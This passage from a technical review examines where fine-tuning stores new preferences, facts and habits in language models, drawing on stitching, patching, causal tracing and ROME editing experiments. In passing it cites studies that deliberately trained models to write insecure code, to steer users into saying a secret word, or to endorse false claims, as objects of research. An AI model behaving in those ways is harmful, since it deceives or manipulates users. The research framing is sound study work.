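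The result in Qwen3-14B has another possible explanation. Freezing the late layers forces training to store preferences early, but it also preserves whatever those layers do when the model composes a report. A model trained in every layer might store its preferences early and then distort the report in its altered late layers. Atkinson and colleagues speculate that the fully trained model contains both a faithful early representation and an unfaithful late one. The experiment that froze the early layers instead shows that late training alone does not produce faithful reports, but it does not show whether the cause is that preferences are stored in the wrong place or that training interferes with the readout. Removing only the late adapters from the fully trained model, then asking it for its preference weights again, would help distinguish these two causes.

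The limit also seems weaker when a model can reason in writing. Atkinson and colleagues let the 32-billion-parameter model reason before answering, although its training had never included reasoning. Its faithfulness stayed comparatively high throughout training and did not collapse early, as it did with direct answers. This was a single run, but it suggests that a model can still report preferences stored in late layers. The model might, for instance, work through an imaginary choice in writing, which would feed the information back to its early layers.

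No fixed layer number separates updates that change beliefs from those that change only outputs. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models to take risks, write insecure code or steer a user into saying a secret word, then asked the models about these behaviours. They used a rank-1 adapter on one feed-forward matrix. The best layer was 19 for risk, 6 for code and 16 for the word game, each in a different model. For risk and code, the single-layer adapter produced accurate self-descriptions at least as often as adapters on every layer (100% against 100%, and 85% against 82%). For the two secret words, it did so somewhat less often (66% against 72%, and 56% against 68%).

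Wang and colleagues likewise found that single adapters for risk preference worked best around layers 20 to 30, much higher than the best layers for the function above. Answering "risk" when asked to choose between risk and safety is also an easier test than stating five numbers for each of 100 characters. A general push towards the concept of risk may be enough to pass it.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to factual beliefs. The freezing experiment used one model, and the preferences belonged to characters the model was told to imagine. There is no fact about whether Gregor Samsa dislikes noisy washing machines, and nobody tested whether the model would maintain these preferences when challenged. A false claim about baking temperatures contradicts a temperature the model has already learned, so storing the claim in early layers might not be enough to replace the old one.

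*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a critical review of research on self-reports, notes that these experiments test stable traits rather than the computation behind a single answer. This limits what they can show about introspection but makes them more relevant to beliefs, which should also be stable.

Results from a second model family offer some support. In Gemma-4 31B, a faithful adapter also stored preferences earlier than an unfaithful one. But while faithfulness lagged behind decision performance in Qwen3-32B, in Gemma-4 31B it either rose together with decision performance or stayed low.

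### Late adapters that learn the answer format

Tasks with a definite right answer make it easier to separate learning how to answer from learning what to answer. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) gave models short programs containing chains such as A = pear, C = A, F = C, and asked for the value of F. Each program mixed two or more chains, so the model had to follow the right one back to its starting word. Thirteen base models could follow only 1.4 to 3.6 lines with at least 80% accuracy.

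Jin and colleagues then trained a rank-8 adapter that acts directly on the residual stream at the input to one layer. At layer 14 of 36 in Qwen3-8B, the adapter raised accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%. At layer 26, the model learned to answer with the starting word of one of the two chains, but picked the right chain barely more often than chance (54.5% against 50%). The number of lines the model could follow dropped abruptly, from 20.5 with the adapter at layer 20 to 5.2 with it at layer 21.

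The reason is that the adapter only started a process in which the frozen middle layers passed information about each line's chain to later lines. It did not follow the chain itself. An adapter placed after those layers could not start this process because they had already run.

A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times, allows a clean test of this explanation. Ouro-1.4B has 24 layers and normally runs them four times. Jin and colleagues first applied an adapter only in the last pass. At layer 6, it let the model follow 21.6 lines. At layer 20, it taught the answer format, but the model followed only 2.6 lines, compared with 2.5 before training. When the layer-20 adapter acted in every pass, the model could follow at least 24 lines, because the middle layers ran again after it. So training at layer 20 failed only when no useful computation followed.

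The same pattern appeared on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Ordinary LoRA on layers 0 to 20 of Qwen3-8B raised accuracy by 11.0 percentage points, nearly as much as LoRA on all layers (12.8), while LoRA on layers 21 to 35 added only 0.4. Jin and colleagues also trained each quarter of the network separately, to keep the number of trainable layers equal. From the lowest quarter to the highest, accuracy changed by +9.0, +9.4, +4.9 and −3.1 points. Late layers contributed more in Llama-3.1-8B, where training them alone added 10.7 points, about half the gain from training every layer.

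These experiments put the facts in the prompt, so they show where a model can learn to use information, not where it stores facts. But generality depends on using information this way. For example, to set an oven correctly, a model must combine the baking temperature with the rest of the program. If a late update supplies the temperature only after the layers that combine facts have run, the model cannot combine it with the rest of the program in that forward pass.

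*How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar division in a model that handles images and text. The researchers taught LLaVA-OneVision five skills in turn, including counting objects and reading clocks. Training the first 23 of the 28 layers in its language model worked about as well as training all 28 and caused much less forgetting. Training only the last 5 taught the model little.

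Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of capacity in the last 5 layers. But those layers contain about 1.2 billion weights, while the Qwen3-8B adapter that solved 24-line chains had only 65,537. The tasks are different, but a shortage of trainable weights seems an unlikely explanation, and their position is a better candidate.

When all the layers could learn, the last four or five did have a large effect: they accounted for most of the shift in the model's token scores. After training on counting, the model answered a request to describe a photo of boots by counting the boots. Its general test scores fell, then partly recovered after training on medical images, where the answers were more varied. Zhu and colleagues conclude that much of the apparent forgetting was a bias towards a certain kind of answer. This fits the part of the layer hypothesis that assigns the form of an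 answer to late layers. (They found a similar contrast between kinds of module, which a later section takes up for attention and feed-forward training.)

Training only the last layers can be enough when the desired change is one of style. *Beyond Temperature* (2026) studies hyperfitting, in which training a model until its loss is very low makes its generated text less repetitive. In TinyLlama-1.1B, adapters on only the last few layers did almost as well as adapters on every layer, scoring 0.517 and 0.523 on the paper's measure of agreement. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, adapters on the last five layers did better than adapters on all of them. Unlike following a chain of references, reducing repetition apparently needs little computation in the layers after the update.

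### Reliance and sufficiency

Researchers can test which layers matter for something a model has learned in two ways. They can train every layer, then disable the updates in some of them and see what stops working. This shows which updates the trained model relies on. They can also train only some layers from the start and see whether the model learns, which shows which layers are sufficient. The two methods can give different answers, as Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Audio Grounding and Answer Selection in Audio LLMs*.

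They trained two models to answer multiple-choice questions about sound recordings. In the trained Qwen2-Audio, disabling the updates in layers 16 to 23 caused the largest drop in accuracy. Yet training those layers alone achieved almost nothing:

| Layers trained in Qwen2-Audio | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| 0–7 | 53.1% |
| 8–15 | 54.8% |
| 16–23 | 47.0% |
| 24–31 | 49.2% |
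| All | 55.3% |

Training only layers 8 to 15 was nearly sufficient. Again, the number of trainable weights doesn't explain the difference, since a rank-4 adapter spread over all layers had roughly as many weights as a rank-16 adapter on one band but reached only about 48%. The bands covered both the audio encoder and the language model, so some of the benefit of training layers 8 to 15 may have come from better processing of the sound.

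Cho and colleagues suggest that updates in different layers work together. For example, when training updates all layers at once, an early layer may learn to produce a signal that only an updated later layer can use. Disabling the later update then makes the signal useless, and training only the later layer doesn't produce the signal. If training updates only the early layers, they have to produce the signal in a form that the original later layers already use.

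So even if a fine-tuned model depends mostly on its late updates, training may have changed more than its output. The large late-layer changes that Bohnet and colleagues measured under LoRA are weaker evidence still, because the size of a change doesn't show whether the model relies on it or whether it would be enough to produce the trained behavior. Atkinson and colleagues tested reliance by removing adapters from Qwen3-32B and sufficiency by freezing layers in Qwen3-14B, and both experiments point to early layers. Together they make a stronger case than either would alone, even though they used different models.

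Training only a few layers can also fail whichever layers are chosen. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the other model that Cho and colleagues tested, the best band of layers reached 54.5%, compared with 62.1% for training all layers. A late-only adapter's failure is therefore informative only when an early-only adapter of similar size succeeds on the same data. The comparison of equal quarters in Qwen3-8B meets this condition. The two-copy test suggested for LoRA and full fine-tuning would extend the comparison to false claims if early layers were trained in one copy and late layers in the other.

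## Exchanging layers and internal states between a base model and its tuned version

The experiments on audio models suggested that a late update may depend on early updates from the same training run. This dependence is hard to detect with tests inside a single fine-tuned model. If disabling the late updates removes a new answer, the late layers may have produced that answer by themselves or relied on something the early layers learned.

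Model stitching can separate these cases. It feeds the output of one model's lower layers into the other model's upper layers. This works because the two models share an architecture and started from the same weights. If the tuned upper layers produce the new answer from the base model's activations, that answer doesn't require the changes to the lower layers.

### The four-cell test

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, turns this idea into a measurement. (This is not the Zhou of *LIMA*.) The test cuts the network at a boundary about 60% of the way up. The "state" is the residual stream at that boundary, and the late layers are everything above it. Either state can go into either set of late layers, which gives four combinations. For each one, Zhou computes a margin:

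Y(state, late layers) = score of the tuned model's token − score of the base model's token

The two tokens come from the first point at which the models, continuing the same text, would choose different next tokens. The scores are logits, the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities, and one extra logit multiplies the odds between two tokens by about 2.7. Swapping in the tuned late layers then has two effects, one after each state:

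Δ(base) = Y(base state, tuned late layers) − Y(base state, base late layers)

Δ(tuned) = Y(tuned state, tuned late layers) − Y(tuned state, base late layers)

C = Δ(tuned) − Δ(base)

C is how much more the late change raises the margin when it follows the early changes learned with it. Suppose training makes an early layer write the number 2 into an unused part of the stream and a late layer add that number to the margin. Given the base state, the late layer reads 0 there, so Δ(base) = 0, Δ(tuned) = 2 and C = 2. If the late layer instead learns to add 2 regardless of the early layer, both effects are 2 and C = 0. Restoring the old late layer in the tuned model lowers the margin by 2 in both cases, so that test can't distinguish them.

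Zhou found both patterns in real models:

| Tuned model | Δ(base) | Δ(tuned) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on mathematics prompts | +3.43 | +3.28 | −0.15 |
| Average of five instruction-tuned models, on mixed prompts | +0.76 | +2.44 | +1.68 |

OpenMath2 is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics. Its late layers raised the margin by more than three logits whichever model's early layers had run first, and its C was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the instruction-tuned models, which have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, the late layers had less than a third of their effect when they ran on the base model's internal state. C was positive in all five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. It stayed positive at every boundary between early and late layers that Zhou tried, including one that left only the final layer above it.

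So a large late effect may or may not need the earlier changes. Across seven descendants of Llama-3.1-8B tested on the same 1,400 prompts, C ranged from −0.54 (OpenMath2) to +2.20 (the final version of Tulu, an openly documented assistant). Further training on raw code or biomedical text gave values near zero on those prompts, although biomedical training gave +0.28 on biomedical prompts. Of these, training on biomedical text is the closest to training on new facts. But a near-zero C could also mean that the late layers hardly changed, and Zhou gives no separate late effects for biomedical training that would help check this.

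C doesn't distinguish beliefs from reports. All three updates in the toy model have C = 0 because each changes only one side of the boundary, but only one of them changes the belief. C can show whether a late change is self-contained. In instruction-tuned models it usually isn't, which counts against interpreting "the late layers matter" as "only the output changed".

### Identical answers, different division of work

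Released models differ in their data, methods and amount of training, so comparing them can't show what makes a late change depend on earlier ones. Zhou therefore trained pairs of LoRA adapters on the same problems and answers, with the same adapter settings and number of updates. Each answer was written in plain text, in one of two structured data formats, or backwards. One adapter in each pair learned from prompts that requested the form in ordinary English, and the other from prompts that replaced that instruction with an invented code, such as "::DAX::". Both adapters produced the requested form at least 99.8% of the time.

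C was 5.56 logits higher with the codes than with ordinary instructions on Qwen3-4B (95% confidence interval 3.07 to 9.47) and 4.18 higher on Llama-3.1-8B (2.11 to 6.70). The difference was positive in all six pairs of training runs. The sign of C itself was much less consistent. It was negative in all three Llama runs with ordinary instructions and in two of the three with codes. When Zhou scored only the correct token and ignored the competing one, the difference on Qwen fell to 2.15.

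A plausible reason is that the base model already represents "answer in this format" when it reads an English request, so the tuned late layers can work from the base state. The code has no meaning to the base model, so the tuned early layers must first connect it to a format. Zhou offers this as an interpretation, since C does not identify the mechanism. But the two kinds of adapter did use the early and late layers differently, and comparing the sizes of their weight changes or their answers would not have revealed this, because both were nearly the same.

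Researchers can also exchange much smaller parts. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, copied the weights of single attention heads from an instruction-tuned model into its base model, and measured how far each copy restored an internal direction associated with following the instruction. There were too many feed-forward neurons to test one by one, so they estimated each neuron's effect from gradients. They then did the same with activations in place of weights. The weights that restored the direction tended to be in early layers. Heads in the middle layers gathered the signal and passed it on, and later components turned it into text.

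This qualifies the earlier claim that the final layers drive instruction following. A late component's activation can be decisive because it relays what earlier weights produced. Sun and colleagues judged success by one internal direction they had chosen beforehand, so their map may miss weights that help a model follow instructions in some other way.

### Who wrote this text?

Zhou's margins show which model's token wins, but not whether that token is right or what the model represents. Laubrock applied exchanges to a question with a known answer: whether a human or an AI wrote a text. The material was German and consisted of 300 short chat messages, 103 newspaper segments and 238 textbook summaries. The corpora are private, so other researchers cannot repeat this part of the study. For each text, Laubrock took the model's answer from the probabilities of two words, "KI" (AI) and "Mensch"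 (human):

score = log P("KI") − log P("Mensch")

Signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, separates how well a judge can tell two classes apart from the judge's tendency to favour one answer. The first quantity is the sensitivity, d′:

d′ = √2 · z(AUC)

Here AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human text, and z converts a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. An AUC of 0.5 gives d′ = 0, one of 0.76 gives about 1, and one of 0.24 gives about −1. A bias towards answering "human" lowers every score by the same amount and leaves d′ unchanged, so bias alone can't make d′ negative. A negative d′ means the model ranks the texts in the wrong order.

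This measure suits the task because the ranking behind a model's answers can be good, bad or inverted even when the answers barely vary. In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts.

The linear probes had a median d′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the summaries. The models' answers were far worse. After post-training, Qwen3-8B's answers had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper segments, and Gemma 3 12B's had a d′ of −0.81 on the chats. With the prompt held constant, post-training lowered d′ by 0.34 on average across six model families (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and d′ fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The average is more dependable than the individual results, because only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a fall under all three of Laubrock's prompt wordings.

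A classifier that only counted words did as well as the probes or better, so the probes had found nothing deeper than ordinary differences in vocabulary and style, which the models were failing to use.

### Early weights, late positions

Two of the models, Apertus 1.5 8B and OLMo 2 7B, have published checkpoints from each stage of post-training and showed a clear change to locate. On the textbook summaries, their sensitivity fell during supervised fine-tuning, the stage that trains a model on example answers. Laubrock stitched the checkpoints from before and after this stage:

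| Lower layers | Upper layers | d′, Apertus | d′, OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Tuned | Tuned | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Base | Tuned | 0.59 | −0.01 |
| Tuned | Base | −0.50 | −0.48 |

Both models have 32 layers. The Apertus hybrids switch models after layer 8. The OLMo 2 hybrids take either the first 16 layers from the base model or the first 6 from the tuned one.

In both models, sensitivity depends mainly on whether the lower layers are base or tuned. For Apertus, the swap is made at the same layer in both directions, so Zhou's subtraction applies, with d′ in place of logits. The tuned upper layers raise d′ by 0.16 when they receive the base model's state and by 0.46 when they receive the tuned model's, so C is +0.30. All of the harm comes from the tuned lower layers, which lower d′ by 0.93 when paired with the base model's upper layers. The tuned upper layers recover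 about half of that loss. If fine-tuning had only changed the final wording, the result would have depended on the upper layers.

These numbers are best treated as rough, because the hybrids, which nobody deploys, can behave unlike either parent model. Three of the four in the table lie outside their parents' range, and one with a single tuned layer below 31 base layers reached +0.73, better than both parents. When Laubrock stitched the same checkpoints together and tested them on simple factual statements, the hybrids stayed within or close to the parents' range. But the models were good at that task, and swapping layers more easily disturbs judgments that are near chance.

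On the chats, the changes to the early layers were necessary for the effect of fine-tuning but not enough to produce it. Replacing the early tuned layers with base layers removed most or all of the effect, as before. This time, however, placing the first 8 tuned layers under the base model's upper layers did not reproduce the effect in either model, and the first 16 were needed.

Stitching shows which layers' weights matter, but not where in the prompt they act. Laubrock's prompt presented the text, then asked who had written it. A transformer computes an activation for every token position at every layer, so fine-tuning may change the activations at the text or at the question. Laubrock patched activations between the checkpoints at only some positions to separate reading the text from answering the question.

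At layer 16, replacing the Apertus base model's activations at the text positions with the tuned model's left d′ at 0.43, but doing the same at the positions after the text lowered it to −0.42. In the other direction, replacing the tuned model's activations after the text with the base model's raised d′ from −0.04 to 0.41. OLMo 2 behaved the same way at this layer. From layer 14 upwards, swapping activations at the text positions had no effect in either model.

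In the lower layers, the results varied by model. Activations at the text transferred none of the difference at any layer in OLMo 2, but between a fifth and two thirds of it at many layers up to layer 12 in Apertus. In both models, the instruction before the text, which already mentioned humans and AI, also carried part of the difference in the lower layers.

Probes give a similar picture. A probe fitted at the text positions of one checkpoint worked almost as well on the other, with an average loss of at most 0.15 in d′ at any depth. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, the average loss in the upper third of the network was between 0.7 and 1.9. (Many of the probes at the text positions were already at their maximum score, so the chats are the only corpus on which this test could easily have failed.)

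The representation of the text can stay largely intact even when fine-tuning changes weights in early layers, so an update there is not enough to show that a belief has changed. This is consistent with the experiments on invented preferences, in which only training early layers produced faithful reports. Storing new information in early layers may help a model use it widely, but those layers also do other work, including preparing the answer.

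Post-training may still have changed a belief here, a general one about what AI writing looks like. After post-training, several models treated long words, nouns and hard-to-read sentences as signs of AI in the chats, although the AI messages in that corpus used more verbs and more varied vocabulary. Laubrock tested this explanation by putting correctly labelled examples in the prompt. Sixteen examples often helped, but they helped base and tuned models about equally, and the tuned models remained worse in all five comparisons. A mistaken belief about AI style may therefore explain part of the poor performance, but it doesn't explain the gap that post-training created. Nobody checked whether the models would use such a belief in another task, such as imitating AI writing.

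### Negated statements

Post-training had the opposite effect on a task that other researchers can repeat from public data. Laubrock asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes on the base models separated the true from the false ones perfectly, which gives a d′ of 4.54, the maximum for 748 pairs. The base models' answers did not match:

| Model | Base answers | After supervised fine-tuning |
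|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.36 |

Fine-tuning corrected answers that had failed to use information already present in the base models. The failures may have come from mishandling negation. In the two base models, a truth probe fitted on plain statements ranked false negated statements above true ones, as if its scores depended only on whether a pair such as Bokaro and China belonged together, regardless of the "not". After fine-tuning, it ranked negated statements correctly.

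The weights responsible for the repair were mostly in layers 9 to 16, higher than for authorship. Replacing the tuned model's first 8 layers with the base model's preserved the repair, but replacing the first 16 removed it. By the middle of the network, the repair was again at the positions after the statement.

Where the repair began depended on the model. In OLMo 2, copying the tuned model's layer 12 activations at the statement into the base model transferred 82% of the repair, with every other position and every later layer still coming from the base model. The figure was still 75% when the statement came before the question, so the change was not limited to how the model processes a statement after seeing the question. Fine-tuning had changed how OLMo 2 encodes a negated sentence, and the base model's later layers could use the new encoding. The corresponding peaks were 45% in Gemma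 3 12B, 23% in Apertus and 19% in Gemma 3 4B. The Gemma results are less certain because the base models rarely gave either of the two answer words.

This is an exception to the claim that post-training does not change representations. But a better encoding of "not" is different from a new belief about where Bokaro is, and the probes had already found the correct truth value before the encoding improved. Post-training changed little on affirmative statements about diverse facts, where the base models' answers were already close to what probes could read.

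### Two thousand labelled examples

The training data may explain why one judgment got worse and the other better. The supervised data for OLMo 2 contain 2,685 requests to judge statements as true or false among about 939,000 conversations. A search found no request to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. Laubrock therefore ran an experiment. Every run gave the OLMo 2 base model the same 20,000 ordinary conversations, using LoRA adapters in all layers. Most runs added 1,994 short judgments of German news texts, and these differed only in what they taught:

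| Added judgments | New news texts | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Authorship, correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Authorship, random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Topic of the text | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |

The numbers are d′ for the model's answers about authorship. After training on correct labels, the model was excellent at judging new articles and good at judging summaries from a different genre and a different AI, but the same training pushed its answers about the chats below chance. Probes at the text positions still transferred between the base and tuned models with almost no loss.

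The adapters apparently failed on chats because training had connected the answer to a representation that the base model already had. Laubrock fitted an authorship probe to the base model's internal states on news texts, before any of this training, and applied it to the chats. The probe ranked them in the wrong order, because features that mark AI writing in news mark human writing in chats. The tuned models' answers to individual chats followed the probe's scores closely (a rank correlation of 0.68, against 0.04 after training on random labels). A classifier based on word counts from the same news texts predicted the answers less well, at 0.32. Wang and colleagues also use a connection to an existing representation to explain how adapters learn to describe a function hidden behind a codename.

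A small dataset can therefore redirect an answer towards existing information, which can improve or worsen the answer. But the experiment doesn't explain the original decline in d′. The official fine-tuning lowered d′ on the newspaper segments and summaries to about −0.5, while training on about 2% of the conversations, without added judgments, left it close to the base model's level.

### Positions that carry habits and positions that carry facts

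Positions after the text matter for more than authorship. When a transformer generates a word, earlier positions can affect it only through stored vectors, called keys and values, that attention reads. In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) swapped these vectors between base models and their LoRA-tuned versions for 12 trained behaviours. Habits such as always answering in German mostly transferred with the vectors. A base model answered in German when it read the tuned model's vectors for the prompt. A trained tendency to endorse false claims about geography also transferred, most strongly when the swap included the vectors for the answer's tokens. Skills such as converting sentences into a formal notation mostly did not transfer and needed the tuned weights during generation.

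Much of the effect was concentrated at a few tokens that are the same in every training example, such as the markers around the user's message. Answering in German is surely a change in output, not belief, yet the computation that determined the language happened while the model was still reading the prompt. So a change made before the first word of an answer can be as superficial as one made at the end.

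The result depends on the learning rate. A Qwen2.5-7B model tuned at a low learning rate to answer in German stopped doing so when it read the base model's store. One tuned at a learning rate twenty times higher still answered in German 86% of the time. Full fine-tuning followed nearly the same curve as LoRA, but at learning rates about one-eighth as high. If Loos and Eberle had compared the two methods at only one learning rate, they could easily have mistaken its effect for a difference between the methods.

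When an exchange has no effect, the reason is often unclear. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) studied addition in successive versions of OLMo 3. Probes could read the carried digits about equally well after supervised fine-tuning and after the final reinforcement learning. But replacing the activations just before a digit with those from a problem with the opposite carry never produced the predicted sum in 64 attempts. The model may spread the carry over many places, or the replacement may have been made in the wrong place. By contrast, exchanging written reasoning did have an effect. Reasoning written by the final version raised the accuracy of all three versions that read it, so the gain came from what the final version wrote, which the earlier versions could already use.

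None of these exchanges involves a newly learned fact. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) trained four small models on 1,000 invented film facts, such as which actors had starred together. They then ran the base model but switched to the tuned weights at chosen token positions. Activation patching overwrites everything a position has already received from earlier ones, so a successful patch doesn't show whether the position computed the information or only held it. Switching weights avoids this problem.

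With tuned weights at only two positions, the first actor's name and the last token before the answer, the model placed the correct co-star among its top five tokens almost as often as the fully tuned model did. With tuned weights everywhere except those two positions, it almost never did. In some models and sentences, tuned weights at either position alone were enough. The tuned model can attach the new fact to the actor's name as it processes the name, or retrieve the fact just before answering.

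The second route is a problem for the layer hypothesis. In Gemma and Llama models, Nief and colleagues traced most of this route to attention output matrices and feed-forward modules in the last quarter of the network, acting at the final position. The model also needed attention weights trained on sentences of the same form. Late layers can therefore supply a new fact as well as determine its wording. The results were similar when the training reassigned real actors to real films, contradicting what the models might already have learned.

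A fact stored this way may not amount to a belief. If the model retrieves the co-star's name only at the last position and in the last few layers, little of the network remains to combine it with other information in the same pass, just as Qwen3-8B with late adapters could not follow a chain of references. A fact attached to the actor's name early on is available to every later layer and position. Nief and colleagues tested only direct completions, so they could not tell whether the two routes differ in how generally the model can use the fact.

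## Editing single facts at chosen layers

In knowledge editing, a researcher picks a layer, writes one new fact into its weights and checks what the model then outputs. In the experiments on film facts, by contrast, ordinary training determined where each new fact was stored, and the researchers then searched for it. If particular layers store facts, editing those layers should change the model's belief, and editing others should fail or change only its answer.

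The running example here is the Space Needle, a tower in Seattle. The edit is supposed to move it to Paris.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a way of finding a fact and a way of changing it, and most later work builds on both. The search method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. It runs the model three times on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown":

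1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers save all the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses much of the information about which landmark the sentence concerns, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation, at one token and one layer. The later layers then compute as usual.

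The importance of that activation is its indirect effect:

indirect effect = P(Seattle, restored run) − P(Seattle, corrupted run)

If the noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.9 to 0.1 and restoring one activation raises it to 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.4, half of the drop caused by the noise.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the original activations helped most at the last token of the prompt in the last layers, as expected since the model produces its answer there, and at the last token of the subject's name in the middle layers. At that subject token, restoring the state at layer 15 alone recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs there recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered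 only 1.6.

From this they inferred that feed-forward modules in the middle layers take in a representation of the subject and add what the model has memorised about it, and that attention in higher layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward modules could store any fact.

### Writing one fact into one matrix

To test this account, Meng and colleagues tried to write a fact into a single feed-forward module. Their method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats the module as a memory that looks up values by their keys.

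A feed-forward module first turns the incoming vector into a list of neuron activations, which serves as the key, k. A second matrix, W, turns the key into the value, Wk, which the module adds to the residual stream. (These are not the keys and values that attention reads.) On this view, the value for the Space Needle's key includes the information that the tower is in Seattle. ROME changes W as follows:

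1. Find the key. Run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle", and average the keys at the last token.
2. Find the new value. With all weights frozen, search for a vector v that leads the model to answer "Paris" when the module outputs v at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that the tower remains a tower.
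3. Replace W with a new matrix W′:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The matrix C summarises the keys from a sample of Wikipedia text. W′ maps k exactly to v and changes the outputs for other keys as little as possible.

In a simple example, a memory holds two facts, with the key (1, 0) for the Space Needle and (0, 1) for the Eiffel Tower. W and C are both the identity matrix, so each value equals its key, and (1, 0) stands for Seattle and (0, 1) for Paris. Moving the Space Needle to Paris requires v = (0, 1), which gives Λ = (−1, 1) and a new matrix W′ with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). W′ maps the Space Needle's key to Paris and leaves the Eiffel Tower's value unchanged. But it also shifts the value for a third landmark, with the key (0.6, 0.8), by (−0.6, 0.6), which is 60% of the Space Needle's change. An edit can therefore change the values of other subjects with similar keys.

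The change to W has rank one, like the smallest possible LoRA adapter on a single matrix.

Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a test set of 21,919 false statements, to distinguish a stored fact from mere repetition of the target words. After ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the true one for 100% of the edited statements and 96.4% of paraphrases. For related subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was still more probable in 75.4% of cases, down from 78.1% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer scored 87.9% on paraphrases but only 40.4% on related subjects.

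Some edits affected more than the edited statement. After an edit changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. But the edits worked in only one direction. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris does not change how it completes a sentence that begins by mentioning Seattle's iconic landmark. Changing that completion takes a second edit.

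Meng and colleagues also tried ROME at each combination of layer and token. Edits generalised best when made at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18, close to the layers identified by tracing. When they instead edited attention modules in late layers, the model repeated the new answer without generalising. The layer hypothesis predicts both results.

### Edits that work in the wrong place

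Those comparisons used averages over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked whether the match also holds for individual facts. If it does, and tracing points to layer 17 for the fact that the Space Needle is in Seattle, then editing layer 17 should work especially well for that fact.

They selected 652 facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model, completed correctly. They traced each fact and used ROME to edit it at nine different layers, one at a time. They measured success with a rewrite score, where P is the probability of the new answer:

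rewrite score = (P after − P before) / (1 − P before)

An edit that raises "Paris" from 0.02 to 0.98 scores 0.96/0.98, or about 98%.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, so edits at that layer worked slightly worse on the facts that tracing located there. At most other layers the correlation was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, while the tracing effect on its own explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

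The average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last, layer 28. Most of the 94.7% therefore probably reflects failed edits at that layer. Near-perfect scores also leave little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues got the same result when they scored paraphrases and related subjects, and when they used another model, another dataset and other editing methods. They also tried erasing and strengthening known facts. In all these tests, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variance.

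An edit at layer 5 can make a model say the Space Needle is in Paris even if tracing finds "Seattle" at layer 17, so a changed answer is poor evidence of where the model stored the old fact. Hase and colleagues suggest that one edited layer can override what several others contribute: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues made a similar conjecture about the middle layers. Tracing and editing also involve different meanings of location, since tracing examines activations and editing changes weights.

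*KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) adds to the doubts about tracing. It traced a fact about the Space Needle and found that the layer depended on the wording. "The Space Needle is located in downtown" gave layer 18, and "You can find the Space Needle in downtown" gave layer 14. For the Eiffel Tower, three wordings gave layers 12, 16 and 20.

Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, edited each fact at every layer, then compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. In Gemma3-12B, both choices gave 100% accuracy on CounterFact's edited statements. On the WikiBio dataset, the best layer for each fact reached 93%, the best single layer reached 85%, and the layer selected using causal tracing reached only 68%. The best layer varied much more between models than between facts.

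Tracing and editing sometimes agree on average. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. In one of them, LLaDA, the layers with the strongest tracing effects were also the best to edit (correlation 0.98). In another, Dream, the correlation was 0.33, because edits kept working in layers where tracing found little effect.

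The problem extends beyond single facts and ROME. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined an influential claim that a few attention heads encode truthfulness. Following the original method, they used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 heads in Alpaca-7B and added a fixed vector to their outputs. The model's answers to TruthfulQA became more truthful, and editing randomly chosen heads in the same way had a much smaller effect. This difference seems to be strong evidence that the chosen heads play a special role in truthfulness.

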